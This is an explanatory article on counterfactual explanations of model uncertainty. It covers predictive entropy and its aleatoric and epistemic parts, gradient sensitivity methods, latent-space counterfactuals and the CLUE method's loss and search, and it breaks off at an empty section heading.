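# Counterfactual explanations of model uncertainty: lowering predictive entropy with small input changes

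## Uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks and what a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation of uncertainty is an altered copy of an input for which a machine-learning model is more certain than it was about the original. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits splits its probability almost evenly between 4 and 9 for one image. If closing the gap at the top of the digit raises the probability of 9 to nearly one, the gap is a likely source of the uncertainty. The approach also works on tabular data. For example, the altered copy of a credit applicant's record might have a different income or number of late payments.

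Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, proposed the central method in this subject, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE). They intended it for practical use. A data scientist who builds a predictor of loan defaults could learn which groups of borrowers the training data under-represent, and collect more data on them. A doctor whose decision-support system is unsure about a patient could learn which of the patient's features to look at again. The field is still small, and a July survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describes explaining uncertainty as a largely open direction.

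CLUE combines Bayesian estimates of a neural network's uncertainty with counterfactual explanations of automated decisions, and it needs a generative model to do so.

### From a distribution over weights to a prediction

An ordinary neural network has one value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Train the same network twice from different random starting points and the weights come out different, though both sets may fit the training data about equally well. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) does not pick one set. It puts a probability distribution over the weights $w$, starting from a prior $p(w)$ that states which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data $\mathcal{D}$ to give the posterior:

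$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the training labels. Weights get a high posterior probability if they give those labels a high probability and are not extremely unlikely under the prior.

To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, the BNN averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

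$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

The result is the predictive distribution. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners draw $M$ sets of weights from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and take the plain mean:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m).$$

In practice, a BNN classifier averages the class probabilities from several networks that share one architecture but have different weights. Antorán and colleagues stored 300 sets of weights for their digit classifier and 100 for each of their models of tabular data. They drew these sets with a form of stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves the weights through the posterior by noisy gradient steps and saves a copy at intervals. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software package for uncertainty-aware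 machine learning, also averages 100 samples but draws them from a cruder approximation to the posterior, which gives each weight its own independent Gaussian.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that sampling's reputation for being too slow for large networks is out of date, because from a good starting point it now takes roughly as long as the optimisation before it. They concede that current uses typically involve only millions of parameters. A common alternative is the deep ensemble, a handful of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Sommer and Rügamer call it a strong baseline, though it is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. The arithmetic below is the same whether the networks are sampled from a posterior or trained as an ensemble.

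### Predictive entropy and its two parts

A predictive distribution over ten digits is ten numbers, and a search for lower uncertainty needs one. The usual choice in classification is predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged class probabilities. With $K$ classes,

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k .$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one class has probability one, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely, which is 0.693 nats for two classes and 2.303 for ten. The minus sign keeps entropy from being negative, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Antorán and colleagues omit the sign from the formula in their appendix, which must be a misprint, since minimising the quantity as printed would drive a search toward the most uncertain inputs.

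High entropy can have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or from overlap between classes, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler. The readings vary slightly, and taking more of them does not make each new one less noisy. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's weights, and more data can reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro's example is a classifier trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one of a cat. It does badly on cats, and more cat pictures would help.

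Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, separate the two inside a BNN. Their reasoning starts from a single member. Once we fix the weights, no uncertainty about the weights remains, so any entropy still in that member's prediction must be aleatoric. Averaging over members gives the aleatoric entropy, and the epistemic entropy is whatever is left of the total:

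$$H_a = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big[p(y \mid x, w_m)\big], \qquad H_e = H - H_a .$$

The remainder $H_e$ is never negative, because the entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies. It is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much learning the true label of $x$ would reduce, on average, the entropy of the posterior over weights. When all members make the same prediction, the true label is no evidence for one over another, so the mutual information is zero.

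Two members and two classes are enough to see this at work. Let one member predict (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), so the total entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. Each member taken alone is fairly sure of itself, with an entropy of

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.325,$$

so the aleatoric part is 0.325 and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.368. Now let both members predict (0.5, 0.5). The average has not changed and neither has the total, but the aleatoric part is now 0.693 and the epistemic part is 0. A user who saw only the averaged probabilities could not tell these cases apart. One committee disagrees, and the other agrees that the input is a toss-up.

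The split has practical consequences, at least on small problems. Depeweg and colleagues generated 750 points from a sine curve whose noise varied along its length, with most of the points concentrated in three regions. Their BNN, which had an extra random input to represent complicated noise, showed high epistemic uncertainty in the sparse areas between these regions, but total uncertainty did not distinguish those areas. They then used each measure to choose new points to label. After 150 rounds, choosing by epistemic uncertainty gave an average test log-likelihood (higher is better) of −1.79, against −1.92 for total uncertainty. The gap was wider on a simulated control problem, at 1.18 against 0.57. There was almost no difference on another toy problem, where the two quantities rose and fell together.

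Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic entropy depend on the model as well as the data. Antorán and colleagues fitted two models to a standard toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons of points. Bayesian logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary, gave high aleatoric entropy along the strip where it could not separate the classes, and epistemic entropy that grew away from the data. A BNN could follow the curved boundary, so its aleatoric entropy was close to zero nearly everywhere. Its epistemic entropy grew only along the vertical axis, so the BNN was quite sure of its answer in some places far from any training point. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly treat the decomposition as a modelling convention, and some critics have objections to it that go beyond its name.

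Regression needs a different measure. When the output is a number, each member typically predicts a Gaussian with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. The average of several Gaussians has no closed formula for its entropy, but its variance is easy to compute, and it splits in the same manner:

$$\sigma^2(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

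where $\bar\mu$ is the mean of the members' means. If two members predict 10 and 14, each with variance 1, the aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 5. Antorán and colleagues use the square root of the total, the standard deviation, which has the same units as the thing predicted.

### Counterfactual explanations

A loan officer who sees an entropy of 0.6 nats knows to be careful with an application, but not what in the application to look at. To show this, CLUE uses a form of explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people affected by automated decisions. Their standard example is an applicant who is refused a loan with an annual income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. In general, the explanation gives the values that some variables had when the model returned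 its score, and other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. The applicant can use this explanation without understanding how the model works inside.

Finding such an explanation is an optimisation problem. The model $f$ stays fixed and the input varies. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, give the usual objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

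$$x_{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_{x'} \;\ell\big(f(x'), y'\big) + \lambda\, d(x', x).$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y'$ is the output we would like to see, $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from $y'$, and $d$ measures how far the new input $x'$ is from $x$. A larger weight $\lambda$ on $d$ keeps $x'$ nearer to $x$. (The original formula of Wachter and colleagues puts the weight on the prediction error instead, and they raise it step by step until the output is close enough to the target.) Gradient descent on $x'$ is the popular method for neural networks, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. Artelt and colleagues survey the complexity results and find that the exact problem is computationally hard for most kinds of classifier, with decision trees among the exceptions.

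The explanation depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies, and adding up the absolute values. Minimizing this sum tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. They compare distances using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from an earlier grade average, an entrance-exam score and race. For one student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, they searched for changes that would lower the predicted grade to the mean. With plain squared distance, the search changed race, which is coded as 0 or 1, to 0.9. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search proposed a grade average of −1.6. With the recommended distance, the search changed only the exam score, to 32.4.

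The word "counterfactual" has another meaning in causal inference, so it is easy to read too much into these explanations. A causal counterfactual sets a variable to a new value and uses a model of causes and effects to work out what else would have changed. Wachter and colleagues use no such model and treat the variables as if they were independent. They admit that this is naive, but argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to convey to a lay audience, and that one use of an explanation is to spot mistakes in a record, where a single entry can be wrong on its own. The work on uncertainty follows them. Antorán and colleagues disclaim explicit causal assumptions, and Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, describe their counterfactual images as "bearing no relation to causal inference". So if a model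 is uncertain about an applicant and certain about a copy with a higher income, it does not follow that a pay rise would make the model certain about the applicant. A real pay rise might come with a new job and a new address, which would also change the model's inputs.

### Why the search needs a model of realistic inputs

The objective above does not require $x'$ to be possible. Antorán and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who is told that the application would have succeeded had the applicant's age been −10. Suppose the network's approval score rises as age falls. The network can compute a score for −10 as easily as for 40, so if subtracting several decades gives a smaller $d$ than the necessary change in income, the negative age minimises the objective, even though it is useless to the applicant as an explanation.

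For a table, one can forbid such values, and Wachter and colleagues do so in a second experiment, on diabetes risk, by capping each variable at the range seen in the training data. Images are harder because every pixel can be within its legal range while the whole picture is random noise. Small, barely visible changes to a photograph, known as adversarial perturbations, can also flip a classifier's answer, and Wachter and colleagues point out that these are mathematically the same as counterfactuals. They concluded that it matters at least as much for the new input to come from a possible world as for it to be close to the original, and that counterfactuals for images would have to wait until someone could characterise real images. Current benchmarks also measure plausibility. *CEL* (2026), a library for comparing methods, has separate scores for whether a counterfactual reaches its target,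 how far it moved, how many features changed, and how probable it is under a density model of the data.

A search for inputs with low uncertainty can end up in regions with no training data if the BNN is confident there. A BNN should be uncertain about inputs unlike those it was trained on, which would keep the search near familiar inputs, but the half-moons example shows that this isn't guaranteed.

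CLUE's remedy is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE has two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps an input to the mean and variance of a Gaussian over codes, which are short lists of numbers, and the decoder maps a code back to an input. During training, the VAE draws a code from the encoder's Gaussian, decodes it, and adjusts both networks so that the result resembles the original. The training loss also penalises differences between the encoder's Gaussians and a standard normal distribution, which keeps the codes clustered around the origin. The space of codes is called the latent space. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, which Antorán and colleagues compress to 20. Most settings of the 784 pixels are noise, but most codes near the origin should decode to something like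 a digit. Changing the code therefore changes the input while keeping it near the data manifold, the region where realistic inputs lie. Perez and colleagues, who also use a VAE, acknowledge that it is arguably not the best model for producing sharp images. They choose it because it trains stably and because the encoder provides a starting point for the search, the code of the original input.

To explain uncertainty, we replace the target output $y'$ in the counterfactual objective with low uncertainty, without specifying which class the model should become sure of. CLUE does this by searching over latent codes to minimize a loss that adds uncertainty to distance. It tries to find the smallest realistic change to a given input that would make the model certain.

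## Gradient explanations of uncertainty, 2017 to 2019

Uncertainty sensitivity analysis was the only method for explaining a neural network's uncertainty that Antorán and colleagues knew of before CLUE. It scores each input feature by how steeply the uncertainty changes with it. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method shortly after the work on splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. It can usefully summarize a whole dataset, but it is much less reliable for explaining a single prediction.

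### Averaging gradients over a test set

Ordinary sensitivity analysis measures how strongly each feature affects a network's output. One takes the partial derivative of the output with respect to the feature at every point of a test set, and averages the absolute values. Depeweg and colleagues put uncertainty in place of the output:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\, U(x_n)}{\partial x_{n,i}}\right| .$$

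Here $U(x_n)$ is the model's uncertainty about the $n$-th of $N$ test inputs, and $I_i$ is the score of feature $i$. The absolute value keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling, but it also removes the sign. A high score therefore shows that the uncertainty depends on a feature, but not whether raising or lowering that feature would reduce the uncertainty.

The original method covers only regression. It gives each feature two scores, one from the epistemic standard deviation and one from the aleatoric. The experiments used 200 sets of weights at each test point and, for each set, 200 values of the extra random input that represents noise in the Bayesian neural network, for a total of 40,000 passes through the network per point. The paper treats a high aleatoric score as a sign of an interaction with an unmeasured variable, which finer measurements might capture. It treats a high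 epistemic score as a reason to monitor the feature and keep it in the range where the model is confident.

They first tried the method on 500 points from a function they had made up:

$$y = 7\sin(x_1) + 3\,\lvert\cos(x_2/2)\rvert\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. Only $x_2$ affects how noisy the output is. They spread $x_2$ evenly between −4 and 4, but drew $x_1$ from a distribution that thins out towards high values, so the model saw few examples there. The scores came out as they should, with $x_1$ responsible for the epistemic uncertainty and $x_2$ for the aleatoric.

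Depeweg and colleagues then applied the method to eight public datasets. In a model of a power plant's electrical output, temperature and ambient pressure had the highest aleatoric scores. They attributed this to complex combustion processes that the recorded features describe only in part, which is plausible but hard to check. A result on a ship's gas turbine is more convincing because its cause is visible in the data. The temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor had high epistemic scores but hardly affected the predicted wear, so ordinary sensitivity analysis would have rated them unimportant. Each of these features is constant throughout the dataset. The model had therefore learned no effect for either, and any departure from the constant value made its predictions highly uncertain.

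### Where uncertainty peaks, the gradient vanishes

To explain one prediction, we can drop the average and keep the gradient at that input. Antorán Cabiscol (2019), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, a Cambridge master's thesis by the later first author of the CLUE paper, turned this into a counterfactual method to serve as a baseline. It takes a single step against the gradient:

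$$x' = x - \eta\,\nabla_x H(x).$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $H$ is predictive entropy, which extends the method to classification. Averaging the absolute changes $|x' - x|$ over a test set gives back the original scores, multiplied by $\eta$. (The thesis also rescales the gradient so that every step has the same length.)

A model with a single feature is enough to show what can go wrong. Let logistic regression give the first of two classes the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The entropy is

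$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which equals $-x$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $x$ is $p(1-p)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dH}{dx} = -x\,p(1-p).$$

| $x$ | $p$ | Entropy (nats) | Slope of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.663 | −0.118 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.475 | −0.224 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.040 | −0.033 |

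The model is most uncertain at $x = 0$, where the slope of the entropy is zero. Sensitivity analysis would therefore give the feature a score of 0 there, although it is the only feature in the model and moving it to 5 would remove nearly all the uncertainty. The slope is steepest near $x = 1.5$, where the model already gives one class a probability of 82%. Rescaling the gradient lengthens the short steps near the entropy peak, but at $x = 0$ the gradient is zero and gives no direction for a step.

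This also happens in models other than logistic regression, since the derivative of any smooth function is zero at a maximum. In the made-up function above, the noise has a standard deviation of $3\lvert\cos(x_2/2)\rvert$, which is largest at $x_2 = 0$, where its derivative is zero. The absolute derivative averages about 1.06 over the whole range from −4 to 4, so $x_2$ still gets a high score, because most test points are not at the peak. But the gradient at $x_2 = 0$ does not explain why the model is so unsure there.

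A gradient also treats each feature in isolation, a drawback that Depeweg and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose we replace $x$ in the logistic model with the product $x_1x_2$, and both features are zero. Changing either one alone leaves the entropy at 0.693 nats, but changing both to 2 lowers it to 0.09. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues later made this a general objection to sensitivity analysis in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024). Other attribution methods, such as that of Perez and colleagues, add up gradients along a path instead of using the gradient at a single point.

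Away from the peak there is a gradient to follow, but the step size matters. In an early workshop version of the CLUE paper, Antorán and colleagues pointed out that a BNN's entropy is not a linear function of the input, so a step that is too long can raise it. They concluded that the step had to be very small, which made the method ineffective. The method also did badly in most of their later comparisons.

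The one-step method is a rather weak baseline. Antorán Cabiscol describes it as CLUE with a single step and no generative model, and takes the gap between the two as evidence that the generative model helps. But in the thesis CLUE also runs for up to 30 steps and penalises distance from the original input, which could partly explain the gap. Multi-step gradient descent in pixel space, with the same penalty, would have been a better control.

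### Adversarial examples for uncertainty

With images, one step can greatly lower the entropy without making the picture any clearer. Antorán Cabiscol demonstrates this on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. A single step lowered one digit's aleatoric entropy from 0.856 to 0.125 nats but produced a noisy-looking image. Because that step targeted only the aleatoric part, the epistemic part might have risen to compensate. Antorán and colleagues therefore repeated the demonstration with total predictive entropy, and again got a noisy digit with low entropy. The step put weight on pixels that are black in every image of the dataset. They call the result an adversarial example for uncertainty.

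These examples are single digits chosen as illustrations. The map of scores averaged over the whole test set is stronger evidence, but it is no better. It resembles white noise, so a reader could not tell from it which parts of a digit tend to make the model uncertain.

One reason is that small changes add up over many pixels. Suppose the entropy has a slope of 0.01 nats in each of an image's 784 pixels. If every pixel moves by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the entropy, a linear approximation predicts a total fall of

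$$784 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.784 \text{ nats},$$

which is more than the maximum entropy for two classes. No single pixel has changed much, and nothing in the calculation requires the changes to form a pen stroke.

The other reason is that most directions in pixel space lead away from realistic digits. If a 20-dimensional code is enough to describe realistic digits, about 20 independent directions near any digit lead to other realistic ones, and more than 700 do not. A direction picked at random would have, on average, only $20/784$ or 2.6% of its squared length along the realistic directions. The gradient is not random, but the BNN's training data do little to constrain its entropy in the other directions. Low total entropy means that the sampled networks were confident and agreed about the noisy image, much as the BNN in the half-moons example was confident in some places far from its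 training data.

### Using a generative model to keep counterfactuals realistic

A remedy already existed for ordinary counterfactuals, which change a classifier's label. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, proposed to search the latent space of a generative model instead of the space of inputs. With $g$ for the decoder, $f$ for the classifier and $y'$ for the label to reach, they solve

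$$\tilde z = \arg\min_{z}\; d\big(x, g(z)\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f(g(z)),\, y'\big)$$

and return $\tilde x = g(\tilde z)$, which they call a manifold guided example, or xGEM. The terms are those of the usual counterfactual objective, with a decoded input in place of a free one. As in the original formula of Wachter and colleagues, the weight is on the prediction error. The search starts from the original input's code and follows the gradient until the label switches.

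The chain rule shows why this helps with noisy images. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the decoder's outputs with respect to the code, the gradient in latent space is

$$\nabla_z\, \ell = J^{\top}\,\nabla_x\, \ell .$$

For a 20-dimensional code and 784 pixels, $J^{\top}$ maps the 784 numbers of the input gradient to 20. This removes any part of the gradient that no small change of the code could produce, leaving a change that the decoder can draw. It does not fix the vanishing gradient, because if $\nabla_x\,\ell$ is zero then so is $\nabla_z\,\ell$. Taking many steps helps with that problem, provided the search starts slightly off the peak, since the slope grows as the search moves away.

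Joshi and colleagues illustrated the idea with points along a parabola and a straight line that separates two classes. An adversarial search takes the short route across the line and can end up well off the parabola, while the latent search follows the curve. On MNIST, they searched for changes to a 5 that would make a simple classifier label it a 7. The classifier switched to 8 first, and some of the images it labelled 8 already looked like a 7 to a person. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this bias towards 8.

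Their main experiment tests hair colour classifiers for bias. They trained one network on photographs of celebrities with black or blond hair, and a second on a selection in which everyone with black hair was male and everyone with blond hair was female. They then generated counterfactuals that changed the hair colour. According to a separate classifier, the apparent gender also changed in 17% of cases for the first network and 43% for the second. Among blond women, the figures were 5% and 50%.

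The increase is large and in the expected direction, but the first network's figures are not all low. When it had to turn black-haired men blond, the apparent gender changed in 46% of cases, possibly because the generative model had seen few blond men and so tended to draw a woman whenever it drew blond hair. The measurement can't separate the classifier's associations from the generator's. Joshi and colleagues list using the generator to approximate the data manifold as a limitation of their method, which CLUE shares.

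The xGEMs search, which is not designed to reduce uncertainty, tends to stop where uncertainty is high. It returns the example at which the label switches. With two classes, the probabilities are nearly equal at that point, so the entropy is close to its maximum.

### The 2019 thesis

Antorán Cabiscol combined the two lines of work in an August 2019 thesis supervised by Tameem Adel and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato, who was also an author of the sensitivity paper. The thesis does not cite xGEMs. It cites two other papers on explaining classifications, by Dhurandhar and colleagues (2018) and Chang and colleagues (2019), for the use of generative models to keep counterfactuals realistic. The later CLUE paper cites both papers and xGEMs.

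In an experiment early in the thesis, Antorán Cabiscol trained a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space on MNIST, decoded points from all over that space and measured a BNN's predictive entropy on each image. Latent codes of the same digit formed clusters. In the gaps between clusters, and far from the centre, the decoded images were poor and the entropy was high. A search that starts from an ambiguous digit can therefore lower the entropy by moving the digit's code towards a cluster.

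The first version of CLUE does this by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = H\big(g(z)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert g(z) - x\rVert_1 ,$$

where $H(g(z))$ is the BNN's uncertainty about the decoded input and the second term is the sum of absolute differences from the original. Antorán Cabiscol saw the lack of a target label as an advantage for regression, where there is no label to flip and so no obvious counterfactual to look for. Lower uncertainty gives the search a goal in both settings. The thesis considers only reductions, on the grounds that a model is confident about a limited range of inputs, whereas there are probably infinitely many ways to make it uncertain.

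For classification, the gain over ordinary counterfactuals is less clear. Antorán Cabiscol concedes that the two might give similar results, since lowering the entropy amounts to raising the probability of one class. The loss also has no term to keep the prediction from changing. Antorán Cabiscol argues that a counterfactual explanation of uncertainty is useful only if the expected prediction stays the same, but leaves that constraint to future work.

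## The CLUE method of 2020: its loss and its search

The 2020 version of CLUE adds a penalty on changes to the prediction, which the thesis had left to future work. Antorán and colleagues first presented this version at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020, and gave the full paper as a talk at the main conference a year later. The two papers use the same loss and algorithm and differ only in some settings.

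### The loss

Write $x_0$ for the input to explain and $g$ for the VAE's decoder. CLUE looks for the latent code $z$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = H\big(g(z)\big) + \lambda_x\,\lVert g(z) - x_0\rVert_1 + \lambda_y\, d_y\big(f(g(z)),\, f(x_0)\big),$$

and the explanation is the decoded result:

$$x_{\text{CLUE}} = g(z_{\text{CLUE}}), \qquad z_{\text{CLUE}} = \arg\min_z \mathcal{L}(z).$$

$H(g(z))$ is the BNN's uncertainty about the decoded input, measured by predictive entropy in classification and predictive standard deviation in regression. The second term sums the absolute differences between the decoded and original inputs across features. In the third term, $f$ is the BNN's averaged prediction, and $d_y$ measures how far it has moved, using cross-entropy in classification and squared error in regression. The weights $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ set how strongly the loss penalizes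 changes to the input and the prediction, respectively. For their main experiments, Antorán and colleagues chose $\lambda_x$ separately for each dataset and set $\lambda_y$ to zero.

A VAE's decoder outputs a distribution over inputs, but CLUE uses only its mean, so a given code always decodes to the same input. $H$ can be any differentiable measure of uncertainty, including the aleatoric or the epistemic part alone. The papers have a plus sign before the distance, but Antorán and colleagues' conference poster has a minus sign, which would make the search favor inputs farther from the original.

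With $\lambda_y$ at zero, the loss does not refer to any class, and the class in which the search ends depends on where it starts. In a model with two classes, small steps that lower the loss raise the probability of the class the model already predicts. JuliaTrustworthyAI, a group that maintains a separate implementation in Julia, warns that CLUE without further penalties returns a more robust example of the original class, and suggests running CLUE on a counterfactual that another method has already moved to a new class. The warning fits many cases but not all. If the search starts close to a tie, a small change can lead it to either class, and Antorán and colleagues show several ambiguous digits whose CLUEs belong to different classes.

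The decoder cannot reproduce an input unlike anything in the training data, so the search returns the nearest realistic input instead. The difference between the two then includes whatever the decoder could not reproduce, whether or not it made the BNN uncertain.

### The search

The algorithm starts from the original's own code and repeats a short loop:

1. The encoder maps $x_0$ to a Gaussian over codes, and the mean of that Gaussian becomes the first $z$.
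2. The decoder turns $z$ into an input, $g(z)$.
3. The BNN evaluates $g(z)$ with its stored sets of weights, and the average of their predictions gives the uncertainty.
4. The distance terms are added to the uncertainty to give the loss.
5. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss back through the BNN and then through the decoder, as far as $z$. The weights of both networks stay fixed.
6. An optimiser changes $z$, and the loop returns to step 2.

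When the loss stops falling, the algorithm decodes the last $z$ and returns it as the CLUE.

The optimiser is Adam, which divides a running average of each gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. With the learning rate of 0.1 that Antorán and colleagues use, each coordinate of the code typically moves by up to about 0.1 per step, however shallow the slope. This helps near an entropy peak, where an ordinary gradient step would be tiny. The thesis version used plain gradient descent with momentum instead. The search runs for 3 to 35 steps, so a coordinate can travel up to about 3.5 units. Since training pulls a VAE's codes towards a standard normal distribution, that is roughly the distance from the middle of the latent space to its edge. In the workshop paper, Antorán and colleagues explain that they use the same optimiser settings on every dataset because the codes always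 occupy about the same range.

Most searches need not run to the limit, because the algorithm stops if the loss falls by less than a hundredth of its starting value for three steps in a row. If the loss starts at 0.9, for example, the search ends after three successive improvements of less than 0.009.

Step 3 takes the most computation. The digit classifier has 300 stored sets of weights, so a 35-step search that used them all would evaluate the network 10,500 times, with a backward pass for each. Batching makes this manageable on a graphics processor. Antorán Cabiscol timed the earlier version, with 100 sets of weights and at most 30 steps, at 53 seconds for 2,000 digits, or about 27 milliseconds each. For the same batch, a single gradient step in pixel space took 1.7 seconds, and U-FIDO, a competing method that searches for pixels to mask and refill, took 530 seconds.

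### Distance across pixels, amounts and categories

Antorán and colleagues chose the sum of absolute differences, known as the L1 norm, because it favours sparse explanations, in which few features change. Moving a feature one unit further from its original value adds $\lambda_x$ to the loss, however far it has already moved, so the move lowers the loss only if it reduces the uncertainty by more than $\lambda_x$. With squared distance, a very small change adds almost nothing to the loss, so every feature that affects the uncertainty moves a little.

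If changing one feature lowers the entropy by 0.2 nats per unit, changing another lowers it by 0.05, and distance has a weight of 0.1, then only the first feature is worth changing under the L1 norm. Under squared distance with the same weight, the best change $\Delta$ to the second feature minimises $0.1\Delta^2 - 0.05\Delta$, which gives $\Delta = 0.25$. The same calculation gives a change of 1 for the first feature, so the user has two changes to read instead of one.

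This argument assumes that features can change independently, which the decoder does not quite allow, because changing one coordinate of the code usually alters many features at once. Antorán Cabiscol observed that CLUEs often consist of large changes to a few features and barely visible changes to all the others, and suspected that the VAE was not flexible enough to change only the important features.

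The features also need a common scale before their distances are summed, or a change of one dollar would count as much as a change of one year. Antorán and colleagues rescale every continuous feature to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They rescale each image as a whole, not pixel by pixel. They encode categories as one-hot vectors, with a 1 for the category that applies and a 0 for each of the others. Changing the category turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, which adds 2 to the distance, as much as moving a continuous feature by two standard deviations.

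That penalty is a convention, and it ignores any order among the categories. In one of the paper's datasets, age comes in three ranges: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Moving someone from the oldest range to the youngest adds the same penalty as moving them to the middle one.

Categories cause a second difficulty, in step 5 of the loop. The decoder outputs a score for each category, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, but the BNN takes one-hot vectors. Suppose the scores for two categories are 1.0 and 0.6. The probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, and the one-hot vector for the likelier category is (1, 0). Raising the second score to 0.7 leaves the vector at (1, 0). Small changes in the scores don't change the loss, so its true gradient with respect to them is zero and gives the search no information about whether switching category might help.

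CLUE addresses this problem with the softmax straight-through estimator. In the forward pass, the BNN receives the one-hot vector. In the backward pass, the algorithm uses the gradient of the softmax, as if the BNN had received the probabilities. In the example, the probability of the first category changes by 0.24 per unit of its own score, so the gradient can keep changing the scores until the selected category changes. Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator is biased but report that it works well in practice.

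### Which inputs get a CLUE

Antorán and colleagues propose using CLUE only when the BNN's uncertainty about a prediction is above a rejection threshold. The system then sets the prediction aside and gives the user a CLUE. If the uncertainty is below the threshold, the system accepts the prediction and explains it with an ordinary method such as LIME or SHAP, which score how much each feature contributed to a class.

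They set the thresholds to reject roughly the most uncertain fifth of each test set. The threshold was 0.5 nats for both the digits and a dataset of credit-card defaults. With two classes, that is the entropy of an 80–20 split. For COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend, the threshold was only 0.2 nats, or about a 95–5 split. The model must therefore have given one outcome a probability of at least 95% for most defendants, which is remarkably confident for a prediction of this kind.

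The reason given for the workflow is that an uncertain prediction may well be wrong, and may depend less on the input than on chance factors in training, such as the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. An explanation of the prediction would then partly explain those chance factors.

They also point out practical problems with LIME and SHAP on uncertain inputs. The user has to pick a class to explain, which is awkward when several are about equally likely. Both methods can score only what is already in the input, but if a digit is ambiguous because part of a stroke is missing, a CLUE can draw the missing part.

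More recent work supports the claim that explanations are less reliable when the model is uncertain. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) added noise to inputs, removed values and shuffled features, then checked whether four explanation methods still ranked the features in the same order. Across four tabular datasets and five types of model, the rankings were less stable where epistemic uncertainty was high. The explanations there were also less faithful to the model. This is good evidence for being wary of such explanations, but testing the argument about accidents of training directly would require retraining the models and comparing the explanations.

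The argument is much weaker for aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a digit is halfway between a 4 and a 9, and every set of weights gives it the same 50–50 prediction. Another training run would probably give the same prediction for the same reasons. CLUE's threshold applies to total entropy, so the workflow withholds the ordinary explanation in this case too.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, reject explanations only when epistemic uncertainty is high. If it is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, they show the nearest training example with a different label, which should be close by in a region where the classes mix. If both are low, they give feature scores. This fits the reasoning about unreliable explanations better than a single threshold does, but it does not tell the user what would make the model more certain.

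### Displaying the difference

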